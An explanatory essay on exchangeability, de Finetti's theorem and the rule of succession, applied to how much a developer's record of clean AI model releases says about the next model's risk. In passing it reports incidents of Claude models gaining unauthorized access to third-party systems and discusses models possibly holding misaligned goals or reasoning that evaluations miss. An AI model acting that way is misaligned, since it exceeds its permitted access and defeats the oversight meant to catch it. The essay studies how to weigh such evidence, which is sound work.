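# Exchangeability and the rule of succession for small records of AI model generations

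## The question and a twelve-release example

Exchangeability and the rule of succession are ideas from probability theory about predicting the next outcome in a series from earlier ones. The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century, gives the probability that an event will occur again after it has occurred some number of times in a row. Exchangeability, which Bruno de Finetti made central to the subject in the twentieth century, is the judgement that a series of outcomes is equally probable in any order. Where that judgement is reasonable, one can pool past outcomes as evidence about the next.

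Both ideas bear on the argument that the good behaviour of a developer's earlier AI models is evidence that its next model will behave well. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued this way in its *Risk Report* of February 2026. It had deployed its earlier frontier models widely, some of them in fairly high-stakes uses, and reasoned that a model consistently pursuing goals at odds with its developer's intentions would probably have left warning signs. Anthropic had seen no such signs, and took this as evidence that its ordinary development process tends to produce models without such goals, at least where a new model broadly resembles the old ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had used similar evidence in October 2025, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. It thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that the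 evaluations would not expose, but judged this unlikely, partly because of experience with previous models.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies feared their unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Such fears are compatible with a good record. How far the record should calm them depends partly on how much a small sample can show, which an invented example makes easier to see.

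### Twelve releases without a failure

Suppose a developer has released twelve generations of a model line, and none has produced a failure. What can we conclude about the thirteenth?

A generation is one released model in the line. A failure is a bad outcome that the person counting has defined beforehand, such as the model breaking into an outside computer system and causing serious damage. The record is the list of past generations, each marked as a failure or as clean. Here, all twelve are clean. The per-generation failure probability, p, is the chance that a given generation produces at least one failure.

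All twelve marks in the example are correct, but actual records are less clear-cut. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems. One dated from January 2026 but came to light only in August, because the company's first search had missed the relevant transcripts. Whether such incidents count as failures depends on the definition of failure, which is itself disputed.

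Twelve is a small number of releases because very different values of p all make twelve clean releases likely. If every generation has the same chance p of disaster, and the generations fail independently of one another, the chance of twelve clean releases is (1 − p)¹². This is about 99% if p is one in a thousand, 89% if it is one in a hundred, and still 54% if it is one in twenty. Someone who considered only one in twenty and one in a thousand, and began by thinking them equally plausible, would favour the lower value after twelve clean releases by odds of less than two to one. A thousand clean trials would be much stronger evidence. They would have a chance of only about four in 100,000 if p were one in a hundred, so that value could be nearly ruled out.

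### Why billions of uses make one trial

Suppose users have sent each of the twelve models billions of requests. Counting requests instead of models would make the record far longer than twelve, but is that the right count?

The reason is that all the requests to one generation go to the same trained model, with whatever flaws its training left in it. Each generation therefore has its own chance that a single request leads to a failure, q₁ for the first, q₂ for the second, and so on. Billions of requests to each of the twelve generations without a failure show that q₁ through q₁₂ are extremely small. But a new training run, with new data and new decisions by the developer, determines q₁₃, and no request to an older model sampled it. Similarly, someone who buys twelve dice from a factory and rolls each of them a million times will know those twelve dice almost perfectly, but will have only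 twelve observations of how often the factory makes a loaded die.

A tiny failure chance per request can still mean a large failure chance per model generation. If a model handles ten billion requests, each with an independent one-in-ten-billion chance of failure, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. In general, if each of N requests fails independently with probability q, the chance of at least one failure is p = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For severe harms, people usually care about p.

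Heavy use still matters because it makes a clean mark more credible, since a model that nobody has used would also have one. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. That evidence about Opus 4.6 came from Opus 4.6 itself. When METR appealed to previous models in October 2025, it was inferring from some generations to another, so the sample size was the number of generations.

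### Trials, priors and posteriors

Each generation in the example is a binary trial, meaning one with two possible results. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989), a history of Laplace's formula, describes the classical treatment of such trials. This treatment assumes that the trials are independent with an unknown probability p, and that every value of p is equally likely before any trial.

Independence means that, for a given p, the result of one generation does not change the chances for another. Two models that learned from the same corrupted data might break this condition, since a flaw in one would make a flaw in the other more likely. Identical distribution is a separate condition, which requires p to be the same for every generation. A thirteenth model with much greater abilities than the first twelve might break it even if it shared no flaw with them, because it could do more damage.

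The words "for a given p" matter because someone who knew p exactly and accepted both conditions would learn nothing about the thirteenth release from the first twelve, just as a run of heads doesn't help predict the next toss of a coin known to be fair. The record is informative because p is unknown. Clean releases make low values of p more credible, which makes another clean release more probable.

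Bayes' theorem, named after the English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the size of the change. A prior is a probability distribution over the possible values of p before one looks at the record. A posterior is the distribution afterwards. For twelve clean releases,

posterior(p) = prior(p) × (1 − p)¹² ÷ C,

where C is the constant that makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. The middle factor is the chance of the record if p has that value. It shrinks only slowly as p rises from zero, so two people with different priors can look at the same dozen releases and go on disagreeing.

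### A prediction and two kinds of bound

People can use a record to estimate different quantities, and they often mistake one for another. A record of one observation is enough to show the differences. Richard Price, who published Bayes's essay in 1764 after Bayes's death, imagined a person new to the world who watches the sun set, not knowing whether it will ever come back, and then sees it return. After this one return, Price wrote, there were odds of three to one "for some probability" of another. Zabell points out that such figures are the posterior odds that the sun's unknown chance of rising exceeds one half, not the odds that it will rise again.

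In terms of the twelve-release example, a sunrise is a clean trial, and p is the chance that the sun fails to return. If all values of p are equally likely beforehand, the posterior density after one clean trial is 2(1 − p). The probability that p is below one half is then three quarters, which gives Price's odds of three to one.

The predictive probability is the chance that the next trial fails, averaged over the possible values of p, each weighted by its posterior probability. For Price's observer it is one third, so the odds on another sunrise are only two to one.

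A credible bound limits p itself. There is a 95% posterior probability that p lies below the 95% upper credible bound, which is about 0.78 for Price's observer. Like the predictive probability, the bound depends on the prior.

A confidence bound does not require a prior. It comes from a procedure, chosen in advance, that gives a figure at least as large as the true p at least 95% of the time over many records, whatever the true p is. After one clean trial, the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.95, because if p were any larger, a clean trial would occur less than 5% of the time. Readers very often mistake the 95% for the probability that p is below 0.95 in the case at hand, but it describes only how often the procedure succeeds.

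| Quantity | Needs a prior? | Value after one clean trial |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive probability of failure | Yes | 0.33 |
| 95% upper credible bound on p | Yes | 0.78 |
| 95% upper confidence bound on p | No | 0.95 |

All three figures come from one sunrise. Quoting 0.95 as the probability of a sunless morning would give nearly three times the observer's own probability, and offering one third as an upper bound on p would claim far more than one sunrise can support. The predictive probability is the natural figure for weighing expected harm against expected benefit. A regulator who wants assurance that p does not exceed some limit needs a bound.

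### What the past has to do with the next case

None of these calculations explains why past trials should bear on the next one. The philosopher David Hume raised this problem in 1739 and again, more briefly, in 1748. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs his argument around the step from "all observed instances of A have been B" to "the next instance of A will be B". Hume argued that this step assumes unobserved cases resemble observed ones, a premise now called the Uniformity Principle. Logic alone cannot establish the premise, since nature could change course without contradiction, and experience cannot establish it either, since any argument from experience already depends on it.

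Zabell dates some of the basic results in Bayes's essay to between 1746 and 1749, and suggests that Hume's 1748 book prompted them. But the mathematics still assumes the missing premise, by stipulating that the next trial has the same p as the earlier ones. The logician George Boole made much the same complaint in 1854, that the rule of succession presupposes a fair analogy between observing events and drawing balls from an urn. Laplace himself, after calculating the odds of another sunrise from repetition alone, immediately added that they were incomparably greater for anyone who understood the principle behind days and seasons.

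With AI models, extra knowledge of this kind can lower confidence as well as raise it. Anthropic wrote in its February report that its argument from past models depended on experience with a model that was similar in training and not dramatically less capable, and that the argument could not show in advance that all future models would be safe. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was a bigger advance in capability over its predecessor than earlier releases had been over theirs. The company therefore gave the argument less weight, but did not drop it.

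This is where two claims tend to run together. Give each generation its own failure probability, p₁ for the first, p₂ for the second, and so on. One claim is that the average of p₁ to p₁₂ was low. The other is that p₁₃ is low. If all thirteen values are equal, the claims amount to the same thing, which is probably why people pass from one to the other without noticing. If the values can differ, the record bears directly on the first claim only. For independent generations, the chance of twelve clean releases is

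(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₂),

and p₁₃ does not appear in it. Let the first twelve generations each have a failure probability of 1%. The chance of a clean record is then 89%, and it stays at 89% whether the thirteenth model's failure probability is 1% or 40%.

Even the first claim, that the twelve models had a low average chance of failing, is an inference from the fact that none of them failed. Twelve models with an average chance of one in twenty could easily have produced the same record.

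The difference between the claims matters in practice. In the same April update, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned release to date but judged it to pose more risk than any earlier model because it was more capable. A developer that holds this view of its newest model cannot use the average of the older ones as its estimate for the new one without some correction. To apply the record to the thirteenth release, one needs a reason to think that p₁₃ is related to the twelve values before it. The values need not be strictly equal, since de Finetti's work on exchangeability showed how a weaker judgement can suffice.

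## Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A person who makes the weaker judgement about thirteen generations claims that nothing they know makes one order of the outcomes more probable than another with the same number of failures. They need not claim that all thirteen have the same failure probability. De Finetti stated the condition in a 1928 paper, which Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015) translated into English as *The characteristic function of a random phenomenon*. If n trials contain h successes, he required every possible order of successes and failures to have the same probability. Statisticians now call such a sequence exchangeable.

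De Finetti thought that coin tosses would be exchangeable, even if the coin might be faulty, as long as it is always thrown the same way. One marksman's shots at a target would not be, because the marksman may improve with practice or grow tired, and hits will then bunch together. Rainy days also bunch together, while the days on which a neighbour shaves at regular intervals are too evenly spaced. De Finetti's practical test was to imagine noticing a pattern in the order of the results. The trials pass if one would attribute the pattern to chance rather than to a circumstance likely to produce it again in another run.

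The English philosopher W. E. Johnson had published the same idea in 1924 as the "permutation postulate". Zabell recounts that before Johnson, defenders of Laplace's rule had to argue that observing nature is like drawing balls from an urn, an analogy Boole had questioned. Johnson replaced the analogy with a condition that anyone can check against their own probabilities.

### Three generations

A line of three generations, each marked F for a failure or C for clean, has eight possible sequences. They fall into four groups by number of failures, and exchangeability requires the sequences within each group to have equal probability. The figures below are invented but meet this condition.

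| Failures | Sequences | Probability of each | Probability of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | CCC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | FCC, CFC, CCF | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 2 | FFC, FCF, CFF | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 3 | FFF | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Exchangeability does not constrain the relative probabilities of the groups. Here three failures are as probable as two, which might suit someone who thinks that a developer's process is either sound or badly broken. Even so, someone who judges thirteen generations exchangeable has to assign only fourteen group probabilities, rather than a separate probability to each of the 8,192 possible sequences.

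Exchangeability implies that every position in the line has the same chance of failure. In the table, the sequences with a clean first generation are CCC, CFC, CCF and CFF, and their probabilities add up to 0.84. The sum is the same for a clean second or third generation. So someone who gives each of twelve old models a 1% chance of failure and the new one 40% does not judge the line exchangeable.

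Generations can be exchangeable even if they come from different models. Suppose that one of two models cannot fail and the other has a 20% chance of failing, and that we have no idea which came first. The sequences FC and CF then each have a probability of 10%. The two outcomes are exchangeable for us, but not for an engineer who knows which model came first. Fortini and Petrone stress in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that, in de Finetti's approach, exchangeability expresses the information a person has and is not a physical property of the sequence.

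### Urns for a finite line

Any exchangeable line of finite length behaves like draws from an urn. Zabell derives this in two steps. Let S be the total number of failures in a line of n generations. S must take exactly one of the values 0, 1, …, n, so the probability of any particular sequence is

P(sequence) = w₀ P(sequence | S = 0) + w₁ P(sequence | S = 1) + … + wₙ P(sequence | S = n),

where wₖ is the probability that the line contains exactly k failures. This much holds for every sequence, exchangeable or not.

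The second step uses exchangeability, which makes all arrangements of a given number k of failures equally probable. We would get the same probabilities by filling an urn with k balls marked F and n − k marked C, and drawing them all at random without replacement. The whole line is therefore equivalent to picking one of n + 1 urns, containing 0, 1, …, n failure balls, and then emptying it ball by ball, where urn k is picked with probability wₖ. The last column of the three-generation table gives the probabilities of picking the four urns.

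This is de Finetti's theorem for finite sequences. Only one set of weights fits a given exchangeable sequence, and any set of non-negative weights that add up to one produces an exchangeable sequence. The urns are a way of calculating from a judgement of symmetry, and using them doesn't require believing that a developer picks an urn.

For the twelve clean releases and a thirteenth still to come, there are fourteen urns. Twelve clean draws rule out every urn with two or more failure balls, because only one ball is left. The urn with no failure balls would have produced the clean record for certain. The urn with one failure ball would have produced it only if that ball came out last, which has a chance of one in thirteen. By Bayes' theorem,

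P(thirteenth fails | twelve clean) = (w₁/13) ÷ (w₀ + w₁/13) = w₁ ÷ (13w₀ + w₁).

This is a special case of a formula that de Finetti published in 1937 for every finite exchangeable sequence. The formula doesn't contain the unknown p. It depends only on how probable a line with exactly one failure seemed before the first release, compared with a line with none. If no failures seemed six times as probable as exactly one, the thirteenth model has a 1 in 79 chance of failure, or about 1.3%. If exactly one failure seemed three times as probable as none, the chance is 3 in 16, or about 19%. Equal weights give 1 in 14, as does Laplace's rule.

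### The theorem for endless sequences

The urns depend on the length of the line, and usually nobody knows how many generations a developer will release. De Finetti's better-known theorem removes this dependence by assuming that the judgement of symmetry would hold for a line of any length.

Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates*, proves the theorem by starting from the urns and letting the sequence grow. A few draws from a very large urn hardly change its contents, so putting the balls back makes almost no difference. Suppose one ball in ten is a failure ball. Without putting balls back, the chance of twelve clean draws in a row is 14.7% from an urn of 20 balls, 26.1% from one of 100 and 28.0% from one of 1,000. With each ball put back before the next draw, the chance is 0.9¹², or 28.2%. As the urn grows without limit, the draws become independent trials with a fixed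 failure probability p, equal to the share of failure balls, and the probabilities of picking the various urns become a probability distribution over p.

The result is that for any infinite exchangeable sequence of binary outcomes there is exactly one distribution μ over the values of p from 0 to 1 such that

P(sequence) = ∫₀¹ pˢ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(p)

for every sequence of n outcomes with s failures. The expression pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ is the probability of the sequence if the generations fail independently with probability p. The integral averages that expression over all values of p, giving each the weight that μ assigns to it. Statisticians call μ the mixing distribution.

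A person who judges an endless sequence of generations exchangeable may reason as if every generation had the same unknown probability of failure p, with μ as its prior. The calculation with twelve clean releases assumed this. De Finetti's theorem derives it from the judgement that order doesn't matter, which people may find easier to assess than a claim about an unobservable probability. The theorem also connects p to outcomes, as the long-run share of failures in the sequence.

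Fortini and Petrone illustrate the "as if" in de Finetti's theorem with an urn of white and black balls. A person who judges the draws exchangeable calculates as though someone had first picked the urn's composition at random from a prior. In fact the composition is fixed, and the prior describes what the person knows about it. Similarly, a prior over p for a line of AI models does not imply that the developer's failure rate was drawn at random.

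### Why exchangeable outcomes are not independent

Exchangeable outcomes need not be independent, though the two properties are often confused. If the outcomes were independent, the record would be useless for predicting the next generation. The three-generation table shows the difference. Before any release, the chance that a given generation is clean is 0.84. After one clean release, the chance that the next is clean rises to about 0.90, since CCC and CCF together have a probability of 0.76, and 0.76 ÷ 0.84 is about 0.90. After two clean releases, it is 0.70 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.92. After a failure in the first generation, it falls to 0.50. If the outcomes were independent, all these figures would be 0.84.

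The dependence comes from not knowing p. Suppose a developer's process is either sound, with a 1% failure probability per generation, or flawed, with a 30% probability, and the two seem equally likely at first. For either value of p, one generation's outcome has no effect on another's. But someone who does not know p starts with a 15.5% probability that the first generation will fail. After twelve generations without a failure, their probability that the thirteenth will fail drops to about 1.4%, because the record makes the sound process much more likely.

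In a 1928 paper translated by Alvarez-Melis and Broderick, de Finetti noted that the numbers of successes after one trial, two trials and so on must depend on one another. He also proved that, for an exchangeable sequence, a success or a failure leaves a person's probabilities unchanged if and only if p is known in advance. In *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, Huttegger (2016) makes the same point about a broader family of prediction rules, where independent trials allow no learning from experience.

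### When the infinite theorem fails

A finite sequence can be exchangeable even when no prior over p reproduces its probabilities. The statistician Persi Diaconis gave the simplest example in 1977. An urn holds one failure ball (F) and one clean ball (C), and we draw both. FC and CF each have probability one half, while FF and CC are impossible. Swapping the draws leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the draws are exchangeable.

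Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, show why the integral fails. If the infinite form held, the probability of FF would be the average of p² under μ, which is zero only if μ puts all its weight on p = 0. The probability of CC would be the average of (1 − p)², which is zero only if μ puts all its weight on p = 1. No distribution can meet both conditions, so FF and CC could not both have probability zero.

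Such a case could arise with AI models. Suppose an insurer learns that exactly one of a developer's two releases caused a serious incident, but not which one. If the first turns out to be clean, the second must have caused it. Under the infinite form, by contrast, learning that one model is clean never makes another less likely to be clean.

The general reason lies in the correlation between outcomes, which measures whether a failure in one generation makes a failure in another more likely (positive) or less likely (negative). Score each failure as 1 and each clean generation as 0. In a mixture of independent trials, the covariance of any two scores equals the variance of p under μ. A variance cannot be negative, so the correlation cannot be either. In a finite line it can. For N exchangeable outcomes that each have variance σ² and correlation ρ with one another, the variance of the total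 number of failures is

Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

This cannot fall below zero, so ρ cannot fall below −1/(N − 1). This lower bound is −1 for two generations, about −0.08 for thirteen and about −0.01 for a hundred. It approaches zero as the line grows, so an infinite exchangeable line cannot have negative correlation.

Kerns and Székely prove that de Finetti's integral representation holds for every finite exchangeable sequence if negative weights are allowed. In the two-draw case, a weight of 2 on p = ½ and of −½ on each of p = 0 and p = 1 gives exactly the right probabilities. But a degree of belief can't be negative, so these weights are not a prior in the ordinary sense. Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, in *Information-theoretic de Finetti-style theorems*, conclude that the theorem's failure for finite collections limits arguments for its practical relevance.

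### How large the error can be

The infinite form can still be a good approximation if the generations in question are a small part of a much longer exchangeable line. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, measured how good. Take the first k outcomes from an exchangeable line of n, where each outcome has c possible values. Their probabilities lie within a distance of

2ck/n

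of some mixture of independent trials. Their main tool was a comparison of draws from an urn with and without replacement. As Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) explain in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, the distance is twice the largest gap in the probability of any event, so it runs from 0 to 2.

Suppose that the twelve past releases and the thirteenth belong to an exchangeable line of 100 generations. There are two possible outcomes, so c = 2 and the bound is 2 × 2 × 13 ÷ 100 = 0.52. The probability of any one event could then be wrong by up to 0.26. This is far too loose for the example of the sound or flawed process, where the probability of twelve clean releases followed by a failure is only about 0.0065, one-fortieth of the permitted error. Guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point on every event would take a line of 2,600 generations. The bound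 is uninformative if the line ends with the thirteenth model, because it is then 4, which exceeds the largest possible distance.

The error in a particular case may be much smaller than the bound. For the urn of 100 balls with ten failure balls, the chance of twelve clean draws was 26.1% without replacement and 28.2% with it, a gap of about two percentage points. But no proof could improve on the k/n rate in general, because *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* also contains examples in which the distance grows at that rate. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) restates one of them for an urn with equal numbers of two colours, where the distance is roughly proportional to the share of the urn drawn.

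A newer result is more useful for rare events. *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* (Ye, Bergh and Datta, 2026) deals mainly with quantum systems, but its theorem also covers ordinary outcomes. For 13 generations out of 100, it guarantees that some mixture of independent trials gives every event at least 74% of its exact probability. The best earlier bounds of this type guaranteed only 44%. The mixture's probability for twelve clean releases followed by a failure is therefore at most about a quarter too low, but it could be far too high. The predictive probability is a ratio of two such probabilities, and both can be wrong.

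For a short line, then, the finite form is safer. It is exact for any length and covers negative correlation, but it requires stating how many generations the line contains and how probable each total number of failures is. The infinite form requires extending the judgement of symmetry to an unlimited number of imaginary later models. De Finetti allowed for trials that one can only conceive of, but assuming symmetry across them is a large commitment when the technology changes with every release.

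### What the theorem leaves open

Neither form gives a reason to judge a line exchangeable. De Finetti, as Huttegger explains, regarded exchangeability as a personal judgement about the structure of a situation, which presupposes knowledge of that situation. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, especially in his early work, instead treated such symmetries as requirements of rationality, so that a person with no evidence about the order of outcomes ought to assume exchangeability. It is inconsistent to draw conclusions from exchangeability while denying that it holds, but consistency alone does not require anyone to accept it.

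De Finetti's view fits AI models better. Someone given thirteen model names in shuffled order, with no dates or descriptions, can treat the models symmetrically out of ignorance. People who cite a developer's record know which model is newest and often know much about how it differs from the others, so they need a reason to set that knowledge aside. If they have such a reason only for models of the same kind, they can use what de Finetti called partial exchangeability, which treats models symmetrically within each class but not across classes.

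The theorem only partly answers Hume. Zabell calls de Finetti's solution to the problem of induction "a profound achievement", because anyone who judges past and future observations exchangeable must, to be consistent, expect future frequencies to resemble past ones once the record is long enough. The judgement of exchangeability takes the place of the Uniformity Principle in Hume's argument. It is more precise, and people can argue about it case by case, but it is still a premise that the person brings to the record.

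The theorem does not supply the prior either. It gives exactly one mixing distribution for each exchangeable set of probabilities, but it does not determine which exchangeable set to use. In a long record the choice hardly matters, because almost any prior ends up concentrated near the observed frequency, but twelve releases are too few for that. Two people can agree that thirteen generations are exchangeable and that the first twelve were clean, yet one can put the chance that the thirteenth fails at 1.3% and the other at 19%, the figures obtained from the two sets of urn weights.

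## Laplace's rule of succession and its rivals

The figures of 1.3% and 19% came from different opinions, before the first release, about how many failures a line of thirteen generations would contain. Laplace's rule of succession replaces such opinions with a standard assumption that every value of p is equally likely beforehand. After twelve clean releases, it gives the thirteenth a failure probability of one in fourteen, or about 7.1%.

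### How Laplace reached the rule

Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), introduced the method with an urn that holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. This result was certain if both balls are white, and had a chance of 1/4 if only one is. Anyone who thought these two possibilities equally likely at first should now give them probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5. The chance that a third draw is white is therefore 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

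The rule of succession does the same with every value of p between 0 and 1 in place of the two possible urns. Suppose that n generations have produced s failures. The predictive probability of another failure is the chance of the record followed by a failure, divided by the chance of the record alone. With equal weight on all values of p,

P(next fails) = ∫₀¹ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

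The last step uses the standard result that the integral of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ from 0 to 1 is a! b!/(a + b + 1)! for whole numbers a and b.

The chance of twelve clean releases, averaged over all values of p, is 1/13, and the chance of thirteen is 1/14. The difference, 1/182, is the chance of twelve clean releases followed by a failure. Dividing it by 1/13 gives 1/14, the chance that the thirteenth release fails given that the first twelve were clean. If one of the twelve had failed, the rule would give 2/14, or 14.3%.

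The same answer follows, without integrals, from placing fourteen points at random on a line from 0 to 1. One point marks p, twelve stand for the past generations, and one stands for the next generation. A generation fails if its point lands to the left of p, which happens with probability p. The clean record means that p lies to the left of all twelve past generations, so the thirteenth generation fails only if its point is the leftmost of the fourteen. That point is equally likely to take any of the fourteen places in the order, however the other thirteen are arranged, so the chance of failure is one in fourteen.

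Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He dated the start of recorded history to 5,000 years before his time, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the odds on another sunrise were 1,826,214 to one. The same rule puts the odds on a clean thirteenth release, after twelve clean ones, at thirteen to one. Zabell thinks that Laplace may have been ridiculed more for the sunrise figure than for anything else he wrote, although he qualified it in the next sentence. Laplace also noted that if someone changes the coin at every throw, past throws are no guide to future ones. A developer who built each model generation by a method unrelated to the others would come close to this case.

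### Lines of limited length

In the integral, p is the share of failures in an endless sequence, but a developer's line of generations will end. In 1799 the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier worked out the finite problem. They imagined drawing tickets without replacement from an urn with a fixed number of tickets, white and black in unknown proportion, and assumed that every possible composition was equally likely. For a line of N generations, this assumption gives each total number of failures, from 0 to N, a probability of 1/(N + 1).

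Their answer was again (s + 1)/(n + 2), which does not depend on N. The Victorian historian of probability Isaac Todhunter called this agreement with Laplace "remarkable". The English philosopher C. D. Broad often gets the credit for the result, which he published in 1918, although at least two others had also found it between their work and his.

Zabell uses exchangeability to explain why Laplace's infinite sequence and Prevost and L'Huilier's finite urn agree. A uniform prior on p makes every total number of failures equally probable in a sequence of any length. The probabilities of the totals determine the distribution of an exchangeable sequence, so the first N generations of Laplace's sequence have the same distribution as N draws that empty the urn. In a sequence of four generations, for example, each of the five possible totals has probability 1/5, and a single failure can fall in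 any of four places, so the sequence CFCC (where F is the failure) has probability 1/20. Applying Laplace's rule one generation at a time gives the same result, 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20.

So anyone who uses the rule can ignore how many models a developer will eventually release, and needn't extend the judgement of symmetry to an unlimited number of imaginary models. The rule gives the same answer for a finite urn as for an infinite one only if drawn tickets are not put back. The economist John Maynard Keynes denied that the rule held for a finite urn, but he was considering draws with replacement. A line of models resembles draws without replacement, because each generation enters the record only once.

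Giving equal weight to every possible number of successes is a stronger assumption than it may look. A perfect record then has a prior probability of 1/14 in a line of thirteen and 1/101 in a line of a hundred, so a person who follows the rule is almost sure from the start that a long line will contain a failure.

### Predicting more than one release

This expectation matters when people ask about several future releases. Laplace's rule gives the thirteenth generation a 13/14 chance of being clean. If it is clean, the fourteenth has a chance of 14/15, and so on. When one multiplies these fractions, nearly everything cancels. After n clean releases, the chance that the next z are all clean is

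(n + 1)/(n + z + 1).

After twelve clean releases, the chance that the developer's next three are also clean is 13/16, or about 81%. The chance that the next thirteen are all clean is 13/26, or one half. Someone who treated 1/14 as the known failure probability of every future model would put the chance of thirteen clean releases at (13/14)¹³, or 38%. That is too low, because each further clean release would lower the estimated failure probability of the next one.

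Under Laplace's rule, a clean record is less likely to stay unbroken the more generations are still to come. After twelve clean generations in a line of twenty, the chance that the remaining eight are all clean is 13/21, or 62%. In a line of a hundred, the chance that the remaining 88 are all clean is 13%. In an endless line, the chance that no model ever fails is zero, however long the clean record so far. Zabell uses the same formula to calculate that, on Laplace's data, the sun has only a 56% chance of rising every day for the next 4,000 years.

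The English geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys thought this absurd. He wrote that the low probability the rule gives to a general law "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". Price, Laplace and the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan had all accepted the consequence. De Morgan wrote in 1838 that no finite experience could justify expecting the future to match the past for all time. Most people will side with Jeffreys about sunrises. De Morgan's position is easier to hold about AI models, since few people would expect a developer to keep releasing ever more powerful models without a single failure, but that does not make one half the right figure for the next thirteen.

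### Priors as imaginary trials

The uniform distribution belongs to a family called beta priors, whose densities are proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ for positive numbers a and b. For any member of the family, the probability that the next generation fails is

(s + a)/(n + a + b).

In effect, the prior adds *a* imaginary failures and *b* imaginary clean releases to the record. Laplace's rule adds one of each. With a clean record, *s* is zero, so the numerator contains only the imaginary failures. Under Laplace's rule, the entire 7.1% therefore comes from one imaginary failure.

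Jeffreys proposed a general method for choosing priors that give the same conclusions however one expresses the unknown quantity. For p, the method gives a prior that puts extra weight near 0 and 1, and using it is equivalent to adding half a failure and half a clean release to the record. After twelve clean releases, the probability that the next one fails is 0.5/13, or 3.8%, just over half of Laplace's figure.

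People can choose a and b to reflect what they already know about the subject. The ratio of a to b sets the initial estimate, and the smaller their sum, the further new releases move that estimate in either direction. Suppose two people give the first release a 1% chance of failure. One adds 1 imaginary failure and 99 imaginary clean releases, and the other adds 0.1 and 9.9. After twelve clean releases, the first person's estimate for the next is 0.9% and the second's is 0.5%. If one of the twelve had failed, the estimates would be 1.8% and 5%.

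### Allowing for a line that never fails

No beta prior gives any probability to p being exactly zero. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a prior that does. It puts half its probability on p = 0, meaning that no generation ever fails, and spreads the other half evenly over all values of p. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) reconstruct his reasoning and correct a slip in his printed formula in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*.

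Twelve clean generations are certain if the law holds and have probability 1/13 if it doesn't, as in Laplace's calculation. The record therefore raises the probability of the law from 1/2 to 13/14. The thirteenth generation can fail only if the law is false, which has probability 1/14. If the law is false, Laplace's rule gives a 1/14 probability of failure. The product is 1/196, or about 0.5%. In general, after n clean generations, Haldane's rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2)² that the next one fails.

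Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider a variant that splits the half of the prior reserved for exceptionless laws equally between "never fails" and "always fails". The first clean release rules out "always fails" and so eliminates that quarter of the prior. After twelve clean releases, the chance that the next one fails is 1/105, or about 1%.

The table compares these priors with one more, which gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of p between one in a million and one. It might suit someone who has no idea whether failures happen one time in ten or one time in 100,000.

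| Prior on p | First release fails | Next fails after twelve clean | Next fails after one failure in twelve | Next thirteen all clean, after twelve clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 50% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 50% |
| Jeffreys's | 50% | 3.8% | 11.5% | 70% |
| Half uniform, a quarter "never", a quarter "always" | 50% | 1.0% | 14.3% | 93% |
| Equal weight per order of magnitude | 7.2% | 0.7% | 7.7% | 93% |
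| Half uniform, half "never" (Haldane) | 25% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 96% |

The same twelve releases support estimates that differ by a factor of fourteen. A longer record would reduce the difference between Laplace's and Haldane's figures but increase their ratio, which is n + 2. After a thousand clean releases, Laplace's rule would give about one in a thousand and Haldane's about one in a million. The ratio matters to anyone who multiplies the probability by the size of a possible catastrophe, because the expected loss differs by the same factor.

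One failure would remove most of the disagreement. It would refute the exceptionless law and raise Haldane's figure 28-fold, from 0.5% to 14.3%, while only doubling Laplace's. People who rely on Haldane's rule therefore need to be very sure that each clean mark is correct, because reclassifying one disputed incident as a failure would undo nearly all their confidence.

### Whether "never fails" deserves half the prior

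Haldane's prior is natural for mathematical and physical laws, where a law without exceptions is a serious possibility. Wagenmakers and colleagues use the example of the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸. It is much harder to believe that an AI developer's failure probability is exactly zero.

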